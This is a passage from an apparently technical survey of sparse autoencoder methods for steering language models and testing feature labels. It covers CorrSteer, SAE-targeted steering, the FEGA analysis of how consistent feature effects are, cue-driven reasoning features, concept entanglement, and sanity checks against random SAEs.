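Sometimes the goal is to improve performance on a task, and there is no concept to search for. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) has the model answer a set of questions, then correlates each feature's activation on the generated tokens with whether the answer was correct. It steers with the features that have the highest positive correlations and sets each one's strength to its average activation on correct answers, which keeps the steering close to values the model produces itself.

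The simplest version uses one feature, and a larger one uses the top feature from every layer. A pruned version then tests the features on separate questions and drops those that don't improve the results. This last step is an intervention, so here the correlation only supplies candidates. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B on general knowledge (MMLU), refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) and school maths (GSM8K), in percent:

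| Method | MMLU | HarmBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2 | 46.6 | 54.4 |
| One feature | 53.0 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| One feature per layer | 55.5 | 73.8 | 40.3 |
| One per layer, pruned | 54.7 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| Difference-in-means | 55.1 | 43.1 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8 | not tested | 47.0 |

Steering one feature alone barely helped. Steering one feature in every layer raised the MMLU score by 3.3 points, about as much as difference-in-means or fine-tuning did. Steering probably didn't give the model new knowledge, since its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, did not improve. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama think the features help the model stick to the task's requirements. They also attribute the gain on HarmBench mainly to more refusals, not to better judgement about which requests are harmful. On maths, steering the single feature or the pruned set lowered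 the score slightly. Steering one feature in every layer lowered it by 14 points on average, and the results varied enormously between runs.

CorrSteer did better than fine-tuning on side effects, measured as the share of changed answers that got worse. On MMLU, this share was 20% for the version of CorrSteer with one feature per layer and 41% for fine-tuning.

Correlations can be very poor predictors of the effect of an intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the two by selecting the features with the largest association coefficients and steering them slightly. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects. Depending on the setting, they had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases (50% is chance). Features selected for extreme coefficients are likely to be among the worst cases, but methods like CorrSteer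 pick those features, so the pruning step is worth the extra work.

### Building a vector from measured effects

The methods so far choose among existing features. Chalnev and colleagues' SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS) instead builds a new steering vector, using the SAE to measure steering effects.

To measure a vector's effect, the researchers have the model write many short texts with and without steering. They run all the texts through the unsteered model and its SAE, average each feature's activation over each set, and subtract the average without steering from the average with it. This showed that steering with the month feature leads the model to mention years. Because the comparison uses text the model wrote, it includes how the later layers responded to the steering.

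They repeated this for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear model that predicts the effects *y* of any vector *x*:

$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

Column *M*ⱼ of the matrix gives the direction to push in to raise feature *j* in the model's output. For example, if *M*ⱼ is (3, 4), a push of length 1 along (1, 0) should raise the feature by 3, while a push of the same length along (0.6, 0.8), the direction of *M*ⱼ, should raise it by 5. The feature's decoder direction might be (1, 0), and steering along it would then raise the feature less than steering along *M*ⱼ.

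The offset *b* contains effects that most vectors have in common, such as raising very frequent features with no clear meaning. To reduce these side effects, Chalnev and colleagues subtract the direction that would produce them:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

They tested the method on nine topics by having Gemma 2 2B continue the words "I think". GPT-4o mini rated the texts for whether they were about the topic and whether they were coherent, each on a scale that they converted to run from 0 to 1, and they multiplied the two ratings. At the best strength for each method, these were some of the scores:

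| Topic | Difference-in-means | SAE feature | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 |
| Wedding | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 |
| Christian | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| Conspiracy | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.373 |
| Average of all nine | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |

SAE-TS was the best method on seven of the nine topics. The London result stands out because steering with the "London" feature did not make the model mention London at any strength, but steering with a vector aimed at producing that feature in the text did. Without London, the averages would be 0.34 for SAE-TS and 0.24 for difference-in-means, so the advantage does not depend on that topic. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, SAE-TS was still better on average, but difference-in-means sometimes scored higher.

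The experiment covered only nine topics and did not include prompting, which would make little sense for a model without instruction training. The method also needs a great deal of computation before its first use, and it can only steer towards concepts that the SAE has a feature for. But it avoids the original search's assumption that the direction that detects a concept also produces it.

### When to use a prompt

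Prompting is still the better tool for most practical purposes. If a user can describe what they want and the model follows instructions, a prompt works better than any SAE method tested on AxBench, and it needs no access to the model's activations. Jørgensen and Hansen make the same point about their own method, calling feature steering "controlled damage" and expecting prompting to be hard to beat because companies train their models to respond to prompts.

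When the user has labelled texts but no suitable feature, difference-in-means is the natural first choice for steering, and a small fine-tuning run may work even better. This situation is probably common, since even a large dictionary leaves out many concepts. An image SAE that Kulkarni and colleagues trained on the ImageNet image collection had no feature for 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists based on that collection.

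A feature is most useful when nobody yet knows what to prompt for. For example, the researchers who found the toxic persona feature were not looking for a persona. A prompt could make the model play a villain, but it would not have identified what the fine-tuning had changed.

Steering can also test a feature's label, and this is the use Jørgensen and Hansen recommend to researchers. If steering with a "wine" feature makes the model write about wine on unrelated prompts, the label is unlikely to fit only the texts used to write it. A prompt would have produced better sentences about wine, but that doesn't matter when testing a label.

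## Measuring whether a feature has the same effect in every context

Steering tests usually report an average over many prompts, and the average can show the intended effect even if the feature has the opposite effect on some of them. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) documents this for steering vectors, which researchers compute from contrasting examples without an SAE. The vectors moved the model's answers in the intended direction on average, but 29% to 43% of answers moved the opposite way, depending on the type of prompt used to compute the vectors. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, about half of the answers moved the opposite way.

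Hoang and colleagues use Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to check SAE features for the same problem. They ablate one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and record the change in the logits each time. Each change is a list of about 256,000 numbers, one for every token that their model, Gemma 2 2B, can produce. The changes for one feature form a cloud of points, and FEGA classifies the cloud's shape. If the feature has the same effect in every context, all the points lie in one direction from the origin.

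### Why a fixed direction has varying effects

Ablating a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction from the activation vector, but the rest of the vector differs between contexts, and the later layers process the vector as a whole.

Even simple steps can make the effect vary between contexts. Just before computing the logits, Gemma rescales the vector to a standard length. Suppose this length is 1, and the ablation subtracts (3, 0) from (3, 4) in one context and from (3, −4) in another. Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) without the ablation, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) with it. The ablation therefore changes the rescaled vectors by (−0.6, 0.2) and (−0.6, −0.2). The second number rises in one context and falls in the other, although the ablation subtracted nothing from it.

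Other steps can reverse an effect. Gemma's MLP blocks multiply pairs of numbers that they compute from the vector. If an ablation lowers one number from 2 to 1, the product falls from 6 to 3 when the other number is 3, but rises from −6 to −3 when the other number is −3.

For small edits, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, writes the change in the logits as

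$$\Delta \approx \alpha\, J(h)\, d_j$$

where *h* is the model's vector at the edited layer. The Jacobian *J*(*h*) is a table of how much each logit responds to a small change in each coordinate of *h*. The decoder direction *d*ⱼ stays the same, but *J* depends on the context.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, use the same approximation to split the effect on a concept into three factors. Let *r* be 1 for every token that expresses the concept and 0 for all others. A push along *v* then changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by about

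$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

Capacity is how much the push changes the logits. Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept already is. If its tokens have a total probability of *P*, responsiveness is √(*P*(1 − *P*)), which is 0.5 for *P* = 0.5 and 0.01 for *P* = 0.0001. Other things being equal, the same push would therefore have 50 times as much effect where *P* = 0.5. Alignment is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens over the others and negative if it favours the others.

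Shafran and Geva tested this on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced a direction's effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. They used difference-in-means directions and linear probes (directions learned by a classifier). They did not test SAE features, but the formula applies to any direction, including an SAE's decoder directions.

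If the later layers cause the variation, effects should be less consistent when more layers follow the edit. Duan's measurements on SAE features fit this. Duan added each feature's decoder direction in various contexts, including some where the feature was inactive, and computed the cosine similarity between each change in the logits and the feature's average change. The table gives the range of average absolute cosines for groups of 25 to 32 features.

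| Model | Layers after the edit | Similarity to the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 1 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.21 to 0.22 |

The models and their SAEs also differ in other ways, so the number of layers may not fully explain the result. Including the signs lowered the figure for Gemma to between 0.07 and 0.10, because many effects had the opposite sign to the average. It made no difference for Pythia or GPT-2.

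Duan also tried to use statistics that require no intervention, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of its neighbours, to predict which features would be consistent. The features predicted to be consistent did better on new contexts in the two small models, but not in Gemma or Llama. In larger models, a researcher probably has to run the intervention to find out which features are consistent.

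### From a cloud to a shape

FEGA first scales every change in the logits to length 1, so that only its direction matters. If *v*ᵢ is the direction in context *i* and there are *n* contexts, the average similarity between pairs of directions is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

*C* is 1 if every ablation changes the logits in the same direction. It is near 0 if the directions are unrelated, and it can be negative if they oppose each other.

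A low *C* can suggest that a feature has no consistent effect even when ablating it moves the logits along much the same axis every time. Suppose that ablating a feature in three contexts gives the directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0). The three pairs have similarities of 0.8, −1 and −0.8, so *C* is −0.33. All three directions lie close to a single line, about 11 degrees from the horizontal, but the sign flips in the third context. The squares of their projections onto this line add up to 2.74, out of a possible 3, so the line holds 91% of what Hoang and colleagues call the energy.

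For this reason, FEGA tests for several shapes, from the most specific to the least, and assigns the first one that fits:

- **Directed ray.** The effects all point roughly the same way, with *C* at least 0.80.
- **Axis.** One line holds at least 80% of the energy, and each side of it has at least 15% of the contexts, as in the example.
- **Mixture.** The effects fall into two to four groups, each with its own direction. A feature might have one effect in questions and another in lists.
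- **Low-dimensional subspace.** The effects vary, but 2, 3, 4 or 8 directions are enough to account for 90% of the energy.
- **Structured variation around an average.** The effects share an average direction, and most of the differences from it lie along 2 to 4 further directions.

If none of these fits, FEGA looks for weaker evidence of a shape. A cloud that clearly spreads over many directions gets the label "unresolved", which Hoang and colleagues also call diffuse. A cloud that fits nothing gets the label "undefined". FEGA does not classify a feature with fewer than eight measurable effects.

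The scaling removes the size of the effects, so FEGA separately reports whether that size varies a lot. A feature could be a directed ray and still have a strong effect in one context and almost none in the others.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues expected the shape to depend on what a feature does, and described this with two terms from programming. A program can store a value, such as the word "France", or a pointer, which gives the value's location. Value-like features are tied to fixed information, such as a city's country. Pointer-like features support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, and the prompt determines which word the model should produce.

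*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) provides separate evidence that language models use something like pointers. It studies how a model tracks characters, objects and their states in a story. The researchers found that the vector at a state's token held both an address and the content stored there. When they swapped the addresses and content of two states but left the pointer unchanged, the model retrieved the other state.

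To find both kinds of feature, Hoang and colleagues used five tasks:

- **Copying.** A sequence of random words appears twice in the prompt, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time.
- **Word content.** The prompt assigns arbitrary labels to small sets of words. The model must find one of these sets among other words and give its label.
- **Rule completion.** The prompt contains rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin", and the model must complete one for a new name.
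- **Translation.** Examples in the prompt establish the two languages, but the model must know the translation of the new word from its training.
- **City and country.** The researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city, such as its language.

The copying, word content and rule completion tasks depend on the prompt, so they should involve pointer-like features. The city task should involve value-like features, and translation is a mixture of the two.

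The experiments used three SAEs for the vector after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B: a ReLU, a TopK and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 65,536 features. For every task except the city task, the researchers built 50,000 prompts from 1,000 templates or sets of examples. They kept the features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of the prompts, and applied a similar rule within each template. This excluded features that respond only to particular words. The result was 12 sets of 4 to 78 features, or 239 in total, counting a feature once for each task on which it passed. In the TopK SAE, for example, four of the five copying features were also in the word-content set.

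For the city task, a search algorithm looked for a small set of features that could transfer the answer from one prompt to another. Copying these features' activations from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model answer "Japan". The search selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. The ReLU set is almost 20% of the dictionary, so many of its features are probably only loosely related to countries.

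No pointer-like feature was also in the value-like set for the same SAE. If the two selections were unrelated, about 15 of the 78 ReLU features for rule completion would be in both. The selection methods may have contributed to this separation. A feature active on nearly every prompt might have similar activations for Paris and Tokyo, in which case copying the activation from one prompt to the other would have no effect.

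### Ablating the pointer-like features together

To test whether the pointer-like features influence the answers, Hoang and colleagues ablated each set as a group at the last token of the prompt, leaving the reconstruction error in place. They used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy without the ablation was 100%. As controls, they ablated 20 other groups of the same size, with similar frequency and strength. The table gives the accuracy after each ablation, in percent. For the controls, the last column gives the range of average accuracy across the three SAEs.

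| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 95.7 to 98.3 |
| Word content | 76.5 | 18.4 | 19.9 | 93.4 to 94.7 |
| Rule completion | 71.3 | 47.1 | 17.9 | 92.1 to 95.7 |
| Translation | 89.9 | 72.9 | 66.0 | 97.5 to 98.7 |

On the word-content task, ablating 9 TopK features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched controls left it at 93.6% on average. Ablating the selected features had a larger effect than ablating the controls in all 12 cases, although the difference was small for copying with the ReLU SAE.

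This is strong evidence that the model depends on these groups of features for the tasks, but not that it depends on every feature in a group. Two of the nine features might account for most of their group's effect. FEGA classifies features one at a time, so a feature with an inconsistent effect could be one of the unimportant members of its group.

### How many features have a consistent effect

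The table combines FEGA's labels into broader categories. "A few directions" includes the low-dimensional subspaces, structured variation around an average, and some weaker cases. The table counts only value-like features with at least eight measurable effects.

| Features | Classified or tested | One direction | A few directions | Many directions | No shape fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
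| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

The remaining 26 value-like features were axes or mixtures. Only 14 were axes, so clear sign flips like the one in the example were rare.

Only 1.3% of the pointer-like features and between 0.06% and 1.2% of the value-like ones had one consistent direction, so value-like features were no more likely to have one. Two of the three pointer-like rays may be the same feature, because both come from the Matryoshka SAE, one from the word-content set and one from the rule-completion set, and those sets share about eight features.

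Value-like and pointer-like features differ more in how often their effects lie along a few directions. This was true of 14% to 36% of the value-like features and about 1% of the pointer-like ones. Hoang and colleagues suggest that ablating a "France" feature might make other countries more likely in one prompt and change which languages are likely in another, in which case its effects would vary within limits.

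Part of this difference may come from the number of contexts. Eight directions always fit into eight dimensions, so eight unrelated effects would pass FEGA's test for an eight-dimensional subspace, while 64 unrelated effects would fail it. The pointer-like features are active on almost every prompt, so they should have plenty of contexts. Many value-like features have few, since 5,185 of the 12,900 in the ReLU set had fewer than eight. The published counts don't separate the labels by number of contexts, so it is hard to tell how much this matters. Repeating the analysis with the same number of contexts for every feature would show how much of the difference remains.

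Hoang and colleagues describe the effects of pointer-like features as predominantly diffuse. Only 80 of the 239 features received a shape, and 74 of those had diffuse effects.

The counts also depend on the researchers' thresholds. A feature with *C* = 0.70 fails the test for a ray, but over 64 contexts its effects would have an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to their common direction, which might be consistent enough for steering. A distribution of the scores would show how many features narrowly missed the threshold. Duan's much lower figures for the same layer of Gemma, from a different SAE, suggest that near misses are not the main explanation.

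A feature can also fail FEGA's test even if it always has the same effect on the word it responds to. One of the tests by Cho and colleagues measured only that word's logit, whereas FEGA compares all 256,000 logits and weights them equally. Suppose that ablating a "triangle" feature always lowers the logit of "triangle" by 1 and also shifts every other logit by about 0.004, up or down at random in each context. Together, the small shifts form a vector of length about 2. The similarity between the effects in two contexts would then be only about 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, even though the effect on "triangle" is the same in both. Weighting the tokens by their probability, as Shafran and Geva do, would reduce this problem.

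Rounding error could add to the scatter. FEGA keeps almost any effect that isn't exactly zero and then scales it to length 1. When Hoang and colleagues checked their calculations, they ran the model in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. If they used bfloat16 throughout, a very small effect could be mostly rounding error, which would make the feature look diffuse. Leaving out the smallest effects would test this.

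A feature's measured effect also depends on where it is ablated. Researchers often ablate a feature at the token where it is most active, but *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that this token depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting point, so that each feature had a counterpart in the others. In Gemma 2 2B, the most active token was the same in two SAEs for only 13.9% of features. Differences between SAEs in a given feature's effect seemed to account for 7.6% of the variance in the measurements, but this fell to almost zero when Noël used the same tokens for all six. FEGA mostly avoids the problem because the task determines the position, but its labels apply only to that position. A feature might have a more consistent effect elsewhere in the prompt.

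All of these results come from layer 12 of one small model. There are 13 layers after it, and Arad and colleagues found that output features in this model were mostly in the last third of the layers, so rays may be more common there. Evidence from Shafran and Geva, and from Duan's tests on Llama, makes it likely that effects also vary with context in larger models, but nobody has shown that the proportions are similar.

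### A map of effects

Hoang and colleagues also drew UMAP maps of the features, which they call an atlas. Each point is a feature, placed according to the geometry of its effects, and its colour shows its FEGA label. On the map of pointer-like features, marker shape shows the task, and features shared by all four tasks stand out more.

The atlas shows whether ablating a feature has the same effect across contexts, whereas a map of labels groups features with related subjects. Two features with the same colour may influence completely different words. For example, a "France" feature and a "comma" feature could both be directed rays.

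The atlas leaves out every feature that FEGA could not classify. It shows 80 of the 239 pointer-like features and 2,955 of the 12,900 value-like features from the ReLU SAE. For the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, it shows about a quarter of the value-like features. The maps therefore make the effects look more orderly than they are, and a colour's share of the map is not its share of all the features tested. UMAP also distorts the distances between features, so the counts are better evidence than the maps.

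### What this means for steering

If the effects of a value-like feature lie along several directions, steering with it may change related outputs as well as the intended one. Hoang and colleagues expect pointer-like features to be harder to steer. They suggest that a fixed vector may not be enough to control operations such as copying, and that the intervention may have to adapt to the prompt.

However, a working pointer-like feature should affect the logits differently in different contexts. Suppose that ablating a copying feature lowers the logit of "apple" when the model should copy "apple", and the logit of "car" when it should copy "car". These changes are perpendicular, so *C* is 0, even though the feature raises the logit of the correct answer both times. A researcher could detect this consistency by measuring how much the ablation lowers the correct answer's logit in each context.

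Adding the same vector in every context might also start an operation whose output word depends on the prompt. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) offers some support. It breaks down task vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt, into SAE features and finds "task-execution" features among them. The same task vector can work for many inputs with different answers.

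FEGA also measures the effect of removing a feature where it is active, whereas steering often adds a feature where it is inactive. Hoang and colleagues did not steer with the features they classified, so it is unknown whether directed rays steer more reliably than the other features.

Research on steering vectors makes this plausible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, each a difference-in-means computed from pairs of examples. A vector steered more reliably when the differences within its pairs agreed more closely in direction. That check uses the model's activation vectors at the edited layer, so it can't be applied directly to an SAE feature, which has the same decoder direction in every context. FEGA instead checks for agreement after the later layers. A direct test would steer with the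 25 value-like rays and with 25 diffuse features whose ablations have effects of similar size, and count how often steering with each group backfires on new prompts.

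## Ruling out other explanations and wording the claim

A feature may not represent the concept in its label, even if the label scores well and steering with the feature has the expected effect. The feature might respond to a word that often accompanies the concept, or represent several concepts. The test may also be so easy that almost any feature would pass. To rule out one of these explanations, a researcher needs an experiment that would give a different result if the explanation were true.

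### Features that respond to a cue

Text in which a language model reasons step by step contains more words like "wait" and "therefore" than ordinary text does, so a feature that only detects "wait" can look like a reasoning feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, using six open models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families.

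For each combination, they compared feature activations on worked reasoning with activations on ordinary text from the Pile. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the activations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}$$

If a feature averages 3 on reasoning text and 1 on ordinary text, with a spread of 2, *d* is 1. The researchers kept the top 100 features from each combination. Earlier studies treated features chosen this way as reasoning features.

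Ma and colleagues then found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried single tokens, short sequences, and tokens together with the words that usually come before them. A feature that tracks reasoning should barely respond to this. They measured the rise in activation with *d* again and kept the largest result for each feature. These are the totals for the 14 combinations in their main experiments, which include 1,400 features:

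| Effect of the inserted tokens | *d* | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | under 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Keeping the largest of several results makes a high *d* more likely, and 0.2 is a low threshold. *d* compares the rise in activation with the spread of activations, not with the feature's usual level on reasoning. A feature could therefore show a large effect in this table and still respond much more strongly to real reasoning. But a few words were clearly enough to activate many of the features.

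For the features with a negligible effect, the researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. The model proposed a pattern that the feature might detect and wrote ordinary text containing it. It also paraphrased the reasoning that had activated the feature. The ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of its highest level on the original reasoning samples, and the paraphrase counted if it activated the feature at less than 5% of that level. The researchers ran up to ten rounds for each feature.

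None of the 248 features tested this way passed as a reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them as false leads with high confidence. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

This is a demanding standard, because a feature can fail if a capable language model finds a few exceptions. The same model also made the final classification. Running the search on features with undisputed labels, such as one for French text, would help. If those failed too, the result would be weaker evidence about reasoning.

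Ma and colleagues also suggest why an SAE might favour cues. Suppose that the model's vector for reasoning has a component of 1 along a "wait" direction, and components of 0.1 along each of 100 other directions that vary with the problem. The two parts have the same length, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. If the directions are perpendicular and the standard SAE loss has an activity penalty λ, the best activation for each direction is its component minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.4, the "wait" activation is 0.8 and all the others are 0, so the SAE keeps only the cue. This idealised calculation leaves out how an SAE learns its directions, but it shows how a sparse code could miss a concept that the model spreads across many directions.

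A small steering experiment with three of the features doesn't settle the question. Two of the features lowered accuracy considerably, although the paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal. One reduced accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Guessing would score about 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The researchers had added twice the feature's highest activation, and adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction might have lowered accuracy just as much.

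The study concerns single features chosen by comparing activations. Ma and colleagues accept that a model may represent reasoning across many features, or in features that mix reasoning with cues. Their method is also useful for simpler concepts. To test a "France" feature, a researcher could insert "Paris" into a pancake recipe, then write a separate passage about French politics without naming France or any French city.

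### Features that affect other concepts

Steering with a feature that responds to the right concept may still change other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies this using about 383,000 sentences, generated with a grammar that sets four concepts in each one: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

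The grammar let the researchers control how strongly two concepts were correlated. At a correlation of 0, sentences about science were no more likely than others to be positive. At 1, the two concepts always occurred together. The researchers trained separate SAEs on data with different correlations, using activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, and left the language models unchanged. They then tested the SAEs on new sentences in which the concepts were unrelated. An SAE that had merged "science" and "positive" into one feature would do badly on a negative sentence about science.

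One of their measures was disentanglement, the degree to which each feature helps to predict only one concept. They trained a classifier to predict the concepts from the features and calculated how a feature's importance was divided among the concepts. If *p*ⱼ is the share that belongs to concept *j*, and there are *K* concepts, the score is

$$D = 1 + \sum_j p_j \log_K p_j$$

With four concepts, a feature scores 1 if it matters for only one of them, 0.5 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all four.

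Disentanglement was high for every type of SAE. Most features were related to a single concept, although each concept was spread over several features. It took about ten features to predict a concept nearly as well as the SAE allowed. Correlations above 0.5 in the training data made it harder for most methods, and for classifiers trained with labels, to find a feature that matched a concept.

These results suggest that steering with a concept's best feature should change that concept and leave the others alone. To test this, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on the concept in the model's last layer, so they weren't simply choosing features that detect the concept in the input. They set the feature to five times its highest activation in the training data and used classifiers on the last layer to measure what changed. Their selectivity score is

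$$S = \frac{|\Delta \log p(\text{target})|}{\sum |\Delta \log p(\text{other})|}$$

The sum in the denominator covers the values of all other concepts, such as past tense or the fantasy genre. For example, if steering changes the log probability of positive sentiment by 1 and the log probabilities of eight values of other concepts by 0.5 each, selectivity is 1/(8 × 0.5) = 0.25.

The average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 reported conditions, so the combined side effects were three to four times as large as the intended effect. A few features were much more selective. Selectivity was already low when the correlation between concepts in the training data was only 0.1, and raising it to 0.9 made little consistent difference. Training the SAE on correlated concepts is therefore not the main reason for the side effects.

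Mueller and colleagues then steered with two features at once, and in almost every case the combined effect was the sum of the separate effects. Suppose feature A raises the score for positive sentiment by 2 and the score for science by 1, while feature B raises them by 0.5 and 3. Steering with both would raise the sentiment score by 2.5 and the science score by 4. The result is easy to predict, but a user still can't change the sentiment without also changing the subject.

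They conclude that the features act on separate subspaces, meaning that they change different parts of the model's vector, but don't give independent control of the concepts. The side effects are good evidence that the control isn't independent. The evidence for separate subspaces is weaker, because effects add up in any system that responds linearly, even if the two directions are nearly the same. In the SAEs trained on the last layer, the effects were almost guaranteed to add up, because the classifiers read the concepts from that layer with a linear calculation.

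The experiment used simple artificial sentences, four concepts and two fairly small models. Steering at five times the highest activation is a strong intervention, so some of the side effects may come from its size alone. Still, the results show that a high disentanglement score doesn't remove the need to measure side effects.

### Features that read a symbol

A feature can also track a symbol for a behaviour without helping to produce the behaviour. A small experiment described on an online forum provides a possible example. A researcher fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B to answer with different personalities depending on scores in the system prompt, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Some SAE features had a correlation of about 0.9 with the neuroticism score, but steering with them had little or no reliable effect on the model's personality.

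The researcher next contrasted activations on anxious and calm prompts to get a steering direction, much like a difference-in-means, and confirmed that steering with it changed how neurotic the answers were. They then ranked the SAE's features by how closely their decoder directions matched this direction.

| Features | Median rank | Number in the top 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Those that tracked the number | 7,695 | 0 |
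| Those that distinguished anxious from calm prompts | 70 | 11 |

The researcher's explanation is that the model first reads the number and then translates it into a personality, using different features for each step. But the second group ranks well partly because its features and the steering direction both came from comparing anxious and calm text, so they should resemble each other.

A simpler possible explanation for why the number-reading features didn't work is that the score in the prompt had little effect on the model's responses, so those features had no behaviour to drive. In a later test with 90 responses, the score had almost no correlation with how neurotic the responses were (−0.015).

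The split did not appear for refusal, where 13 features ranked in the top 32 both for detecting harmful prompts and for making the model refuse. One small study can't show how common symbol-reading features are, but it suggests that researchers could test for them by describing the same personality in words instead of numbers. A feature that responds only to the numbers should then stop activating, while a feature for the personality should stay active.

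### Tests that a random dictionary can pass

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI models has the same problem, because SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative.

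Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and made parts of the SAE random. They used three versions, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

- With a **frozen decoder**, every decoder direction is random and stays fixed, while the encoder learns when each feature should be active.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the directions that determine when features are active are random and fixed, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
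- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, the decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the model's real features, a fully trained SAE should clearly beat all three. The table gives two of the results. The first row is the share of activation variance that the SAE explains. The second is a score for changing one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

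| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Changing a fact | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAE also came close on automatic labels, scoring 88% compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE. Another test measured how well a single feature detects a concept, such as the topic of a news item, where guessing would score 0.50. The frozen decoder and the trained SAE both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

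However, the soft-frozen version, which does best, is far from random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Gemma 2 2B's vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given concept. A soft-frozen feature can therefore move from almost no match with a concept to a similarity of about 0.6. The soft-frozen results show that an SAE can score well with directions that are only partly learned. The fully frozen versions are a better test of random directions, and they were clearly worse than the trained SAE at reconstruction and changing facts.

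An autoencoder with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its features can learn to respond to real patterns in the text, and good labels for them aren't necessarily a mistake. The fact-changing test also trains a filter to choose which features to copy from, say, Tokyo to Paris. A suitable group of features can change the fact even if none of them represents a country on its own, so a high score is weak evidence about any single feature.

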